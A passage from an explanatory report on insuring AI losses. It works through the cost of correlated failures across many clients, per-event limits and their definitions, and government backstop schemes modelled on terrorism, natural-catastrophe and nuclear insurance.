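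Gallagher Re addresses correlation more directly in a separate analysis. It argues that narrow testing encourages models to behave alike, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. It also finds that current tests do not measure whether several customers' systems could fail together. The experiments on shared mistakes support this finding better than they support the argument about narrow testing.

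Armilla and Testudo sell the cover that these reports say companies need, and brokers earn money by arranging it. The warnings may still be right, but press accounts of them describe how joint losses could happen without estimating how often they would. The market as a whole has little data. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that most answers were based on opinion, because insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI.

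The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about AI's insurability to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing liability policies already cover many AI losses and that affirmative cover will grow the way cyber insurance did. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) also reports that many existing policies cover AI risks, but that insurers lack reliable data and fear very large losses.

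The history of cyber insurance supports Abraham and Sharkey's view that a market can develop, although CSIS notes that it took about 20 years. This history is weaker evidence on accumulation, because the market has grown for years without a shared failure large enough to threaten insurers. The insured loss from CrowdStrike, for example, was modest.

### One event and a thousand clients

Kevin Kalinich of Aon, quoted by CSIS, says that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The earlier pool of 1,000 clients, each with an independent 2% chance of a loss in a year, shows why. If every loss reaches the policy's $1 million limit, the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year and will rarely pay more than $30 million.

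Suppose one event can also hit 30% of the clients. When it does, the insurer owes another $300 million, or fifteen years of ordinary claims. If this happens once in 50 years on average, it adds only $6 million a year to the expected cost, or $6,000 per client. But the insurer needs access to the $300 million every year, because it doesn't know when the event will come. If investors want an extra return of 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium rises by another $24,000 per client. In total, it goes from $20,000 to $50,000, before the insurer's running costs.

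The event would be rare and would not affect most clients, so in the variance formula it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.07 between any two clients.

An aggregate limit caps the total of several claims. The insurer needs one that caps what it pays to all clients for one event. In many policies, the aggregate limit instead caps what one client can claim in a year, which would not help here because each client claims once. The table shows the effect of a $60 million per-event limit.

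| | No event limit | Event limit of $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's cost for the event | $300 million | $60 million |
| Payment to each of the 300 clients | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Yearly premium per client, before running costs | $50,000 | $26,000 |

The limit makes the policy much cheaper, but the clients bear $240 million of the loss themselves. They would be insured against a loss that hits one client alone, but would have very little cover for one that hits many at once.

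The limit's effect also depends on how the contract defines an event. Suppose the limit applies to the failure of any one AI model, and the 300 clients use models from five providers, 60 clients each. If all five models make the same mistake, this counts as five events of $60 million each. None exceeds the limit, so the insurer pays the full $300 million, even though the limit was written for concentration risk.

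The insurer could instead cap all AI claims in a year at $60 million, whatever their cause. This works even if nobody discovers that the failures were connected. But a client with an ordinary, unrelated loss would share the money with the other 300 or so, and would receive less than $200,000 of its $1 million. Many buyers might not want a policy whose payout depends on other clients' losses.

### Sharing the largest losses with governments

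Governments have backed insurance against other dangers that cause many losses at once. In Britain, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism after bombings in London in 1992 and 1993. Insurers and the government then set up Pool Re, a jointly owned reinsurer that can borrow from the Treasury if its own money runs out. The United States passed its Terrorism Risk Insurance Act after the attacks of September 2001. The act covers only attacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism. Each insurer pays claims up to a fixed share of its premiums, and the federal government pays most of the rest, up to a national cap.

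Since 1982, France has required insurers to include natural catastrophe cover in property policies. Customers pay for it through a surcharge, and the government sets the rate. Insurers can pass part of the risk to a state-owned reinsurer with an unlimited government guarantee. The surcharge makes cover affordable in places that flood often, but gives people there little financial reason to protect their homes or build elsewhere.

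The case for an AI scheme is that a government can borrow after a disaster, while an insurer must hold capital beforehand. If the government paid event losses above $60 million in the earlier example, every client could receive its full $1 million for a premium of about $26,000. Taxpayers would owe $240 million after an event, or an average of $4.8 million a year.

CSIS prefers a design based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear accidents. The operator's own insurance pays first, then the whole industry contributes, and the government pays only after that. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others suggests about $500 million of private cover for AI, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

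These proposals also have backers with a stake in them. People from insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the July report, and both industries could benefit if the state took on the largest losses. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper, which also recommends licensing independent bodies to check AI systems, an idea that Fathom developed.

Deciding when the government should pay would be difficult, because an AI failure may not have a clear time and place, as a bombing or an accident at a nuclear plant does. Even for NotPetya, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought in court for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion in losses. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance which failures of foundation models count, how large the losses must be, and who certifies them. Correlated failures would fit such a definition poorly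 if the claims involved several models and arrived over several years.

If Abraham and Sharkey are right, a scheme may be unnecessary. CSIS answers that an unnecessary scheme would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a guarantee can change behaviour before anyone claims on it. The July report warns that the American terrorism scheme works in practice as a subsidy and cites evidence that it has weakened incentives to reduce risk.

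The scheme would also reward banks for choosing loan tools that make the same mistakes as their competitors' tools. A bank bears the cost if its unusual tool fails alone, but a failure shared with competitors is more likely to be large enough for the government to help. Charging banks more for tools that share their competitors' mistakes could remove this reward, but insurers would first have to test the tools against each other.
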